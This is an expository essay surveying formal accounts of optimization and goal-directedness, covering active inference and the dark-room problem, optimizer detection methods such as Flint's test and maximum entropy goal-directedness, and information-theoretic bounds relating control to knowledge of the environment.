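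Kuhn's other examples concern information. An agent stands in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a punishment in the other, and it can first visit a cue that reveals which arm has the reward. It gets two moves and can't leave an arm once it enters. Proponents of active inference had reported that an expected utility agent is indifferent to the cue and does badly. Kuhn points out that choosing an arm blindly has an expected value of ½·1 + ½·(−1) = 0, while visiting the cue first guarantees 1, so an expected utility maximizer should visit the cue.

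Both results can be right, because they depend on which plans the agent may consider. The fixed plan "visit the cue, then go left" has an expected value of 0, the same as a blind choice. The cue is useful only to an agent that can plan to go left or right depending on what it sees. A bonus for information makes up for the limitation of an agent that must choose all its moves in advance.

The same caution applies to the most recent evidence. Nuijten and colleagues build the full objective of active inference by starting with a planner that maximizes expected reward, then subtracting the entropy of the state each action leads to, and finally adding terms that penalize ambiguous observations and reward learning about the environment's unknown parameters. In three small grid worlds, the full version did better than versions missing some of these parts. A sensing action improved what the agent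 could observe in some of the worlds, while in others it was useful only for what it revealed about the unknown parameters.

So the extra terms change behavior, and the change can help. But if success is measured by reward, no agent can do better on average than one that maximizes expected reward exactly, including the rewards that information makes possible later. The simpler planner probably lost because it only approximates that maximization. Its policy makes each action depend on the hidden state, which the real agent can't see, so the planner assigns no value to observations that would reveal it.

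Kuhn also offers a partial reconciliation. A utility maximizer can take the form of a divergence minimizer if we limit how far deliberation can move it from a prior distribution. The derivation discards a normalizing constant, which is legitimate only if the resulting target is the same for every action. Kuhn assumes that it is, although the formula for the target initially includes the action. Even then, the match with active inference is exact only when the state is visible. When the state is hidden, the limited utility maximizer also assigns value to observations that are random whatever the state is. It would assign value to watching static on a television screen, although Friston's agent would get no information from it.

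### The dark room

Long before these comparisons, critics raised a simpler objection to Friston's theory. If organisms act to minimize surprise, why don't they find a dark, quiet room and stay there? *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between an information theorist (Christopher Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Friston replies that a dark room minimizes the entropy of sensations, whereas the theory is about their average surprise under the agent's own model. An agent that expects a rich environment finds darkness very surprising.

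This is the difference between entropy and cross-entropy. Suppose the worst of our three states is sitting in the dark. Staying there for certain has an entropy of 0 but a cross-entropy of 2.81 bits relative to the target model. Going outside and matching the target has an entropy and a cross-entropy of 1.38 bits. The agent minimizes cross-entropy, so it goes outside.

Many researchers regard this reply as conclusive. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* says the dark-room objection misunderstands the meaning of "surprise", and gives aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples of expectations that natural selection can build in. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a human doesn't expect to spend long periods in the dark, though a bat might. But the objection keeps returning. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle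 in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that there must be more to life than reducing surprise, and the book gives him the same answer as Friston.

Another reply is that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about finding information and useful things outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* rejects this reply because an agent that sought out the dark room would be just as "optimistic" about finding what it expected there. Calling an agent optimistic therefore only means that it has one set of expectations and not another.

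Thornton's main complaint about this reply is that if the agent's model can be anything, the theory is true by definition. He imagines four surprise-minimizing robots that film football matches. Each sees a pink blob in the corner of its image. The first expects sharply defined objects and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a clearer view. The second finds blobs normal and does nothing. The third expects texture everywhere and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands football, realizes that there is a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. Any other behavior would also minimize surprise for a robot with some other model.

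This is the same triviality objection raised against utility functions and codes, but some of Friston's supporters present the flexibility as a strength. According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, we can recast any scheme that optimizes something as minimizing surprise by declaring the optimal values to be the agent's preferences. Friston accepts that a principle of minimum surprise is a tautology. He thinks the free energy principle adds an account of how organisms minimize surprise, for instance by showing that they must perceive.

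Clark suggested that natural selection removes most of the freedom, because robots with useless expectations won't last. Friston went further and claimed that each environment has a single best model, the one with the lowest average surprise. But if the model can change too, the dark room problem returns. For any given stream of sensations, the best model is one that matches it exactly. The divergence is then 0, so the average surprise equals the entropy. It is lowest, at 0 bits, for a creature that sits in constant darkness and expects to, compared with 1.38 bits for the creature that went outside.

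Friston would answer that such creatures exist, in caves, and that "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist". An animal that starves in the dark doesn't keep its sensations constant for long. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on what animals need to survive, and we could have given it without mentioning surprise.

Lang raised a version of this problem under Wentworth's post. If people only try to predict the world, they could sit in a dark room and learn to predict darkness. They might start out predicting a desirable world and learn too poorly to give up that prediction, but Lang wasn't sure whether to believe this. Wentworth's proposal doesn't face the problem, because M2 represents a goal and nobody has a reason to revise it in light of experience. But the proposal can't explain why people want to leave the room, because we built M2 from a utility function that already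 includes that preference.

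## Does the framing help to detect optimizers?

Wentworth's 2021 definition can be applied without first finding an optimizer. It covers systems with no separate part doing the optimizing, as long as they change over time so that the world's expected description gets shorter. We might therefore look for unidentified optimizers by choosing a code, watching many regions of the world, and flagging those whose code length keeps falling. But *Defining optimization*, a research group's page on the search for a formal definition, warns that such a definition may determine in principle whether a system is optimizing without giving us a practical way to find out.

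### What would the detector detect?

To detect an optimizer by watching descriptions shrink, we first have to guess its goal, because for any change, some code will flag it. Suppose we watch a building lot through the summer with the house code from the first section, and flag the lot when its description shrinks from 3 bits to 2 to 1. We chose that code because we guessed that someone wanted a house. Given that guess, we could have noticed the frame and then the house without counting bits.

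A detector that looks for falling code lengths can also misidentify optimizers. Suppose a code for temperatures gives its shortest description to 20 degrees. If a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees all day, the description of the room's temperature never gets shorter, so the detector misses the thermostat. If a cup of tea cools on the table, the description of its temperature shrinks steadily, so the detector wrongly flags the tea.

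To detect the thermostat, we need a baseline. Without heating, the room would have been at 12 degrees, which has a longer description. But once we know the baseline, we have already found the thermostat's effect, and the code only quantifies it. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called working out the default distribution "the entire problem". For example, tacos are easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. To measure how much optimization it takes to get one, most of the work is finding out how much the difficulty differs between the two places.

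Alternatively, we could open a window and see whether the room returns to 20 degrees.

### Flint's test

Alex Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* includes a test of this kind. An optimizing system tends to move from any of a large set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. His simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct it and the program reaches the same answer. A satellite fails the test because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle also fails, because the water was there to begin with and so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

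Flint also looks at whole systems. Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since nobody can earn much without a liver. Flint answers that the person and the economy together are an optimizing system, and that the optimizing can't be assigned to one part of it, just as orbiting can't be assigned to the planet or the star alone.

We don't need a code for a goal to apply this test, because we can find the target set by watching where the system ends up. If a ball is equally likely to start at any of 1,024 spots in a valley and always comes to rest at one of four, the entropy of its position falls from 10 bits to at most 2. That number involves no target model. (Entropy alone would miss the server in the previous section, whose activity became more varied when someone improved it.)

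We have to decide what counts as a configuration. Flint analyzes physically closed systems. Two different exact physical states never evolve into the same state, so a sealed chamber with a building crew inside has as many possible final states as starting states if we count particle by particle. The target set is smaller than the basin only if we count arrangements of boards and ignore details such as the exact motions of the air.

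This choice also affects one of Flint's conclusions. He says billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. That is right if a configuration includes only positions. If it also includes speeds, "every ball at rest" is a small target set that the balls reach however we nudge them. Flint has no obvious reason to reject this target set, since he counts a ball in a valley with several low points as an optimizing system, and a nudge can also change where that ball comes to rest.

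The range of disturbances a system can recover from also matters. A program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation exactly is an optimizer in the everyday sense, but changing a number halfway through the calculation will usually spoil the answer. A ball rolling down a valley, by contrast, recovers from a push but not from a barrier across its path. A robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree, with the robot and ball together more robust than the ball alone.

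He also asks whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Altering a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to another place, while no comparably small change makes a ball roll to a different part of the valley. This test separates robots from rocks, which choosing a code in advance failed to do. However, it requires altering the system rather than measuring description lengths.

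### Compressing behavior instead of the world

Most detection methods compress a record of what the system does, by supposing that it has a goal and predicting its actions from that goal. The framing is about compressing the world, and either kind of compression can occur without the other. A ball settling in a valley compresses the world under a suitable code, but we can predict its path from gravity without supposing a goal. Someone who keeps turning a key in a jammed lock doesn't compress the world, because the door stays as it was, but we can predict every turn by supposing that they want to open it.

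The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this into a calculation. The paper defines a device as a system that follows a rule mapping what it has observed to what it does next, and an agent as a system that has a goal and usually takes the best action for it. An observer works out how probable the recorded actions are on average across all the devices considered, does the same for the agents, and applies Bayes's rule, starting from even odds. This amounts to comparing the lengths of the codes that the two families give the record, with each bit of difference doubling the odds in favor of the family with the shorter code.

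The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The devices based each move on the kind of cell in front and the previous move. The agents took the shortest route to a balloon, with some proportion of wrong moves. The table gives code lengths for the triangle's moves, converted to bits.

| Path | Code length as a device | Code length as an agent |
|---|---|---|
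| Running in circles | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Following the walls | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The first two paths look like those of devices and the next three like those of agents, even when the route to the balloon is roundabout. This is progress on the problem of the rock in the valley. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a falling stone. Saying that it "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the parabola directly. The opposite is true of the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because "it wants to win" is a short description and the mechanical one is a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline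 case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple.

The verdicts depend on which devices and agents the observer considers. The agent code for the fifth path allows the goal to change. Without that allowance, encoding the same path as an agent's takes 132.9 bits, and the triangle is classified as a device. For the random moves, neither family beats a code that uses 2 bits for each of the 100 moves. The method still gives a 92% probability of a device, because it can only choose between device and agent.

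Considering every possible program doesn't remove the dependence. Orseau and colleagues discuss a version that halves a device's weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it. But a planning program can also be a device, so describing any agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits for the planner. Penalizing devices for running time restores the difference between agents and devices, but the agents' planning then goes unpenalized, and everything may look like an agent. They suggest counting the length of the goal twice. This is workable, but we can't tell from the system's behavior that two is the right multiplier.

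### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict on whether a system is an optimizer with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and then moves left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, so its average utility is 0.6. The calculation has four steps.

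1. List every average utility that some policy could achieve, here everything from −1 to 1.
2. For each of these levels, find the policy with the highest entropy. This is the least committal way of doing exactly that well, and it adds no assumptions beyond the level of success.
3. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts the mouse's actual choices, as measured by cross-entropy.
4. Subtract its cross-entropy from that of a uniform guess.

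In symbols, if m is a policy from this family, d is the option the system chooses, and n is the number of options, the score is

MEG = max over m of Σ E[log₂ m(d) + log₂ n],

where the sum runs over the system's decisions and the average is over what it actually does. For our mouse, the best predictor also moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. Its code takes 0.72 bits per move, compared with 1 bit for a uniform guess, so the score is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit. So does a mouse that always avoids it, because the family includes policies that do badly on purpose. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make the scores 0.19 and 0.69.)

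The score doesn't change if we rescale the utilities. In this family of predictors, an option's probability rises exponentially with its expected utility times a "rationality parameter". Doubling the utilities halves the best-fitting parameter, so the predictions stay the same. If we fixed the parameter at 1, doubling the utilities would shorten the code for the perfect mouse's moves from 0.18 to 0.03 bits per move. The free scale factor that made Wentworth's bits a poor measure is not a problem here, because we fit it to the behavior.

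In a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent sees the current state and chooses step by step, the exponential form also makes the score for a known utility function depend on the agent's behavior only through the average utility it achieves. Suppose a second mouse always finds the cheese on the left, but goes the right way only 60% of the time when the cheese is on the right. Like the first mouse, it succeeds 80% of the time, so it also scores 0.28 bits, although it behaves quite differently.

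When we don't know the utility function, we can search a class of them and keep the highest score, but we have to say which variables the utility may depend on. If it may depend on the policy's own actions or on a record of them, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. Wentworth's toy theorem has the same loophole. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that it wouldn't be very insightful to score a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs.

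They also prove that if some nearby variables carry all of a system's influence on a distant one, the system scores at least as high for the nearby variables as for the distant one. An agent with goals for next week must therefore look goal-directed about tomorrow. This makes detection easier, because we don't have to watch the agent for a week. But we can't tell from a high score for tomorrow whether the agent cares about tomorrow itself.

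### Trying it on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. 30% of the time, wind blows it one square further up than intended. The agent gets a reward of +10 in a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

One experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version, first for the actual reward and then for the best utility function that a small neural network could find. The scores use natural logarithms.

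| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score after searching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They interpret the middle column as showing that doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when the task is easier, because more policies would do well by accident. The numbers mostly fit this, although the score rises again from three squares to four. The scores after searching stay high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, as if those were its only goals. In the first row, the utility function found by the search scored lower than the actual reward, so the search can miss the best utility function and its score is only a lower bound.

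The other experiment made the policy increasingly random. With a randomness setting of 0.1, meaning a 10% chance of departing from the optimal policy at each step, the score for the actual reward was only 2.4, and it was close to zero from 0.6 upward. The score after searching fell more gradually, from 26.1 at 0.1 to 2.9 at 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9. The score of 2.4 is probably so low because the score depends only on average reward, and occasional random steps next to a cliff reduce that average sharply. An observer who saw the agent make nine good moves out of ten would surely still have said that it had a goal.

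These are small tests of whether the score gives sensible results when the experimenters already know the goal. MEG also requires access to the environment, because we have to work out how other policies would have performed. The calculation may be intractable in large environments.

### How much of a goal is in the behavior?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their cases are weak objections to MEG. They say that random wandering becomes indistinguishable from pursuing the goal if the maze contains no cheese, or if every path leads into the same black hole. But every policy then achieves the same average utility, so the least committal one is the uniform guess and the score is zero. They reply that zero is also the maximum in the no-cheese case, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed. But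 a score of zero for every behavior seems right when the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard's question about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three goals predict the same moves in the maze, so they get the same score. We can separate them only by changing the situation, for example by swapping the cheese for something else. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice racing for one piece of cheese. The best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

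They conclude that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. That is true, but the fit is still a fact about the system, just as the rock's description really did get longer under the sculptor's code. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) accepts that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. We therefore can't infer a single goal from a high score.

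Uncertainty about beliefs also makes optimizers harder to detect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a fair idea of what it wants. We are often unsure what a language model believes and what it wants. MEG avoids having to infer beliefs by using the actual environment. It therefore scores the person with the jammed lock zero if nothing they do can open the door, and it can't distinguish a mouse that dislikes cheese from one that is wrong about where the cheese is.

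A system may also fail because it lacks skill. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) object that MEG and similar measures reflect performance more than goal-directedness. The example of the two mice with the same success rate supports this objection. They instead divide a model's gain over random choice by the gain it could have made by fully using its abilities. For example, if random choices give a 15 cm tower, the model's measuring skills would allow an 18 cm tower, and it builds a 17 cm tower, its score is 2/3.

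They estimated the abilities by testing each part of a task separately, then had eight language models build towers from three to five simulated blocks. Most of the models scored below 1, often because they measured the blocks too few times. These models date from 2025 or earlier and have long since been replaced, so the method matters more now than the scores.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) add evidence from a language model's internal activity. They had the model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate text versions of grid mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to its performance. But when they included a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. An observer who saw only this behavior might suspect that collecting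 keys was one of its goals. By decoding the model's internal activity, they recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map. Such evidence can help to distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal, which behavior alone often can't.

### A short description in the wrong terms

Finding a compact goal inside a network may still tell us little. According to an objection raised in an online discussion of agency, a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, may minimize a fairly concise "energy function" of its weights and activations whenever it computes an output. This function would look like a utility function and would compress the network's behavior. But it would be about activations, so it might reveal nothing about what the characters the model plays are trying to achieve.

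Some such function exists, because we can penalize each layer by the squared difference between its activity and the activity computed from the previous layer and the weights. The total penalty is zero exactly when the network computes its normal output. But this function is about as long as a description of the network, so it compresses nothing. The objection holds only if a shorter function exists, which remains a conjecture.

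The conjecture, even unproven, exposes a gap in the idea that a goal is real if it is short and predicts well. An energy function could pass both tests without letting us tell whether the system will build houses or knock them down. It would be enough for predicting the next output, but to know what the system will pursue in new circumstances, we would need a goal stated in terms of things outside the network.

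MEG partly avoids the problem because we choose the variables, and cheese can be one of them. But MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply it to utility functions defined on a network's hidden activity, where the objection applies directly. We also have to know which outside variables to try. The reward used in training is an obvious candidate, but a trained system doesn't necessarily adopt it as its goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says a theory that could predict a system's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

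### Do these methods need a code for the goal?

MEG comes closest to using Wentworth's translation. When each option leads to a different outcome, the predictors that favor higher utility are the target models for the utility function, one for each scale factor α. The target model thus becomes a forecast of how a somewhat random agent behaves. For the mouse's utilities of 1 and −1, the target model with α = 1 gives cheese a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8, which is exactly how often the mouse goes for it.

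Unlike Wentworth's equivalence, this forecast can be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues derived the exponential form differently, by maximizing entropy at each level of utility. They needed a model of imperfect agents and a way to score its predictions, but they didn't need the idea that a goal is a code for states of the world.

Orseau and colleagues don't use the exponential form. Their agents make mistakes at a fixed rate, however bad the mistakes are, and the code lengths in their results are ordinary prediction scores for actions. Everitt and colleagues compare average rewards without taking a logarithm, and Flint's test needs only a system we can disturb and watch.

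## Does the framing show that effective agents must model the world?

Wentworth's target model represents a goal, not an agent's picture of the world. The builders' code contains nothing about how lumber becomes a house, and someone could share it without knowing how to build one. So even if maximizing utility means making the world look like a model, it doesn't follow that the maximizer has a model of the world.

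To connect the two, we need an argument that an agent can't reliably get what it wants without information about its surroundings. Not everything that shortens descriptions needs such information. A smooth valley brings every ball to the bottom wherever it started, and earplugs muffle whatever noise arrives. Noise-cancelling headphones do better than earplugs, but only by measuring the incoming sound and playing its inverse. A useful theorem would establish how much of the headphones' advantage depends on that measurement.

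It would also tell us what the information is about. An agent may know the current state of the world, for example that it is raining, or how the world responds to actions, for example that umbrellas keep people dry. Planning requires knowledge of how the world responds, which reinforcement learning researchers usually call a world model.

The best-known attempt to show that effective agents must model the world is the "good regulator theorem" of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), often summarized as the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that it proves much less. Its strong assumptions imply only that an agent that keeps its environment's entropy as low as possible acts deterministically, always taking the same action in the same state. Acting deterministically doesn't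 require a model, since a policy that takes the same action in every state is deterministic but ignores the state.

### Bits observed and bits of entropy removed

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove a more informative result, which first appeared in their earlier *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. The environment starts in a random state X, the agent takes an action A, and the environment moves to a state Y that can depend on both. A blind policy chooses A without regard to X, although it may choose at random. Under a sighted policy, the action depends on X, so the mutual information I(X;A) is positive. The theorem says that

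H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A),

where B is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. If a policy removes more entropy than B, its actions must carry at least the excess in information about the state.

In Touchette and Lloyd's main example, the state is a single bit, which the agent can either leave alone or flip. Neither action reduces entropy by itself, so B is 0. Suppose 0 and 1 are equally likely. An agent that sees the bit can make sure it ends up as 0 by flipping it whenever it is 1, which uses one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. If the agent's sensor is wrong one time in ten, the mutual information is only 0.53 bits. The bit then ends up as 1 in a tenth of cases, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the agent has again removed exactly as much as the theorem allows.

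A controller can also reach the limit by sliding an object toward a target. Suppose the object is equally likely to be anywhere on an 8-meter track, and a sensor reports which one-meter section it is in. This gives the controller 3 bits of information. By shifting the object based on that reading, the controller narrows the range of possible positions from 8 meters to 1, which removes 3 bits of entropy.

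The proof groups a sighted policy's results by action. On the occasions when the agent takes some particular action, the action affects the environment exactly as it would under a blind policy that always takes it. The only difference is that the starting states have another distribution, because the agent chose when to act this way. Since B covers every starting distribution, the entropy within this group can't fall by more than B. Averaging over all the actions gives H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B. The overall entropy H(Y) is at least as large as the average within groups, H(Y|A), so

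H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + H(X) − H(X|A),

and H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information.

A guessing game illustrates what happens when an agent sees only part of the state. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player, who may see its first few bits, guesses the string. The computer outputs 00000 if the guess is right and the string it picked otherwise. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible. The table assumes that the player copies the bits they see and fills in the rest with 1s.

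| Bits seen | Output entropy | Entropy removed | Minimum information implied by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

In this game, B is 1 bit. A blind player removes that much entropy when the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111, with equal probability, because guessing 11111 then guarantees an output of 00000. So if a player sees three bits and removes 0.89 bits of entropy, the theorem gives no reason to think the player saw anything. We can get a better bound by changing the starting distribution. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the player who copies four bits always guesses correctly and removes 4 bits of entropy, so the theorem implies that the player has at least 3 bits of information.

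The inequality can fail if we compare the sighted player with a blind player who faces the same starting distribution, though that comparison may seem fairer. Suppose we change the game so that a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000, and the computer picks between just two strings with equal probability. A player who sees which one it picked can remove the whole bit of entropy. A blind player can do no better than guess one of the two, which leaves an output entropy of 3.48 bits, so one bit of observation makes a difference of 3.48 bits. The theorem still holds, because B is 0 in this game and the sighted player has removed one bit with one bit of information.

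Information can also be wasted. A player of the original game who sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each has 5 bits of mutual information with the state but removes no entropy. Even a player who uses the information well needn't understand the game, because the guesses carry information about this round's string, not about the rule that a match produces 00000. Someone else may have worked out the rule and told the player to copy what appears on the screen.

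### Why the theorem fails for code length

Entropy is only one of the two terms in average code length, so to say anything about goals we need a version of the theorem for the total. Let L(X) and L(Y) be the average code lengths under a fixed target model before and after the agent acts. By analogy, we would expect

L(X) − L(Y) ≤ B′ + I(X;A),

where B′ is the most that a blind policy can save from any starting distribution. This inequality is true, but the mutual information in it is superfluous, because no policy ever saves more than B′.

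This is because average code length is linear in the probabilities, so a policy's saving is a weighted average of the savings for each combination of starting state and action. One combination has the largest saving, and no weighted average can exceed it. If the environment is certain to start in that state, a blind policy that always takes that action achieves this maximum. However many bits a policy saves, we therefore cannot conclude from this inequality that its actions depend on the state.

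The same trick doesn't work for entropy. If the environment is certain to start in one state, there is no entropy to remove, so a blind policy gains nothing from knowing that state. But the state can still have a long description under the target model, so a blind policy can still reduce the description length a lot.

If we instead compare policies that face the same starting distribution, observing one bit can shorten the average code by far more than one bit. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and an agent has to call heads or tails. The target model gives a correct call a code of almost 0 bits and a wrong call a code of about 100. Every policy that doesn't look is right half the time, so its average code length is about 50 bits. An agent that looks is always right, so its average is almost 0. The one observed bit saves about 50 bits of code length, and with a different scale factor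 it could save 5 or 5,000.

The agent does need information to call the coin correctly more than half the time. If it is right with probability q, where q is at least ½, its calls must carry at least 1 − h(q) bits about the coin, where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The minimum is 0.53 bits for an agent that is right 90% of the time, the same as for Touchette and Lloyd's faulty sensor, and 1 bit for an agent that is always right. In this case, the information required depends on how often the agent succeeds, not on how much utility success brings.

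### A password worth a million bits

In a related post, Wentworth conjectured that observing N more bits lets an agent perform at most N more bits of optimization. Here he measured optimization by how flexibly an agent can steer the world. The agent receives a randomly chosen goal, and its optimization is the number of bits an onlooker could learn about that goal from the outcome. For example, an agent that can produce any of eight outcomes on request performs 3 bits of optimization.

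The conjecture holds in a simple case. The agent picks a bit, and the outcome is 0 if it matches a hidden random bit and 1 if it doesn't. If the agent can't see the hidden bit, its choice doesn't change the odds of either outcome. If it can see the bit, it can choose the outcome, so one bit of observation increases its optimization from 0 bits to 1.

But the conjecture turned out to be false. Suppose the agent can send a message of a million bits, but only if it also enters a random 50-bit password. If the password is wrong, the outcome is 0 whatever the message. An agent that has to guess the password is right about once in 10^15 attempts, so its optimization averages about a billionth of a bit. An agent that observes the password can send all million bits, so 50 bits of observation add a million bits of optimization. Each password bit the agent learns roughly doubles its chance of entering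 the right password, so the growth in optimization is closer to exponential than to one for one.

Inferring an agent's knowledge from its power can be misleading. Someone who saw the agent choose freely among 2^1,000,000 outcomes might conclude that it had a very detailed model of its environment, but all it needed to know about the environment was a 50-bit password.

### Divergence from a goal

A 2026 theorem from the research group Dovetail comes closer to linking goals with information. It assumes a goal distribution, which gives the probability each outcome should have in each state. A policy's loss is the divergence between the goal distribution and the policy's actual outcome distribution, averaged over states. If a policy matches the goal perfectly, its actions must carry at least as many bits of information about the state as the loss of the best policy that ignores the state.

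This follows from comparing the perfect policy with a blind one that ignores the state but takes each action as often overall as the perfect policy does. The divergence of the perfect policy's action probabilities from the blind policy's, averaged over states, is the mutual information I(X;A). The environment turns actions into outcomes in the same way for both policies, and passing two distributions through the same process can't increase the divergence between them, so the divergence between their outcomes is at most I(X;A). Since the perfect policy's outcomes are the goal, this divergence is the blind policy's loss. The best blind policy's loss is no greater, so it is also at most I(X;A).

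In one example, it rains half the time, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. The goal is to be outside and suitably equipped with certainty. If the agent's choice can't depend on the weather, its best policy is to flip a coin between taking the umbrella and leaving it, for a loss of 1 bit. An agent that always meets the goal must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. If the agent succeeds only 99% of the time, a correction term in the theorem weakens this bound.

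Touchette and Lloyd's theorem cannot show that even a perfect agent needs to know the weather. An agent that always stays at home, without checking the weather, is certain to fail, so there is no entropy in whether it succeeds. It therefore removes as much entropy as an agent that checks the weather and always succeeds.

The other main example is a service that can break down in six ways. The operator has five repairs, and at least one of them fixes each fault. An operator who always chooses a repair that works must have at least as much information about the fault as the lowest loss possible for an operator who can't observe it. That loss can be hard to calculate directly when several repairs fix the same fault, but a procedure that starts with all repairs equally likely and repeatedly adjusts their probabilities converges on it. The calculation needs only the fault probabilities and a list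 of which repairs fix which faults, so we don't have to observe the operator. For these six faults, the resulting bound is much higher than the one from Touchette and Lloyd's theorem.

A simpler version shows what the bound measures. Suppose there are four equally likely faults and two repairs, each of which fixes a different pair of faults. A blind operator who picks a repair at random succeeds half the time, a loss of 1 bit, so a perfect operator needs at least 1 bit of information about the fault. Identifying the exact fault would take 2 bits, but the operator only has to know which pair it belongs to.

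These examples require the goal to come first in the divergence, D(goal‖outcome). When the goal is certain success, this is minus the logarithm of the probability of success, or 1 bit for a coin flip. In the opposite order, any chance of failure would make the divergence infinite. But splitting average code length into entropy and divergence gives the opposite order, D(outcome‖target), so the theorem is about a different quantity from the one in Wentworth's equivalence.

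The difference affects what agents should do. Suppose it rains nine days out of ten, and an agent that can't observe the weather has to decide whether to take an umbrella. A utility maximizer always takes it and succeeds on 90% of days. Under the theorem's loss, this policy has infinite loss because it has no chance of success on dry days. The policy with the smallest loss takes the umbrella at random 90% of the time, although it succeeds on only 82% of days. This is the probability matching discussed earlier as an alternative to maximizing utility.

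The order also matters in the example of the coin under the cup. With the goal first, the best blind policy has a loss of about 1 bit, which one bit of observation removes. With the outcome first, a blind policy has a divergence of about 49 bits (an average code length of 50 bits minus 1 bit of entropy), and one bit of observation removes all of it. So no one-for-one bound of this kind can hold for the divergence in Wentworth's split.

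An agent that always gets its best outcome, however, succeeds perfectly by either standard. If we take that outcome as the goal, the theorem gives a lower bound on the information about the state that a utility maximizer needs to reach it every time. The bound follows from the agent's perfect success. It doesn't depend on how long the outcome's code is under the target model, or even on whether the agent prefers one alternative to another.

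### What an optimal policy reveals

The information discussed so far is about the environment's state at one moment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much an optimal policy reveals about the way the environment works. They moved from entropy to rewards partly because Touchette and Lloyd's theorem covers only a single step and treats entropy reduction as the only goal.

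Harwood and colleagues consider an environment with n states and m actions. Each combination of state and action has a set of transition probabilities, which say how likely each state is to come next. An observer starts out knowing none of these and treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. They prove that learning which policy is optimal for a given reward gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. That is 3 bits for three states and two actions, and 20 bits for ten states and four actions.

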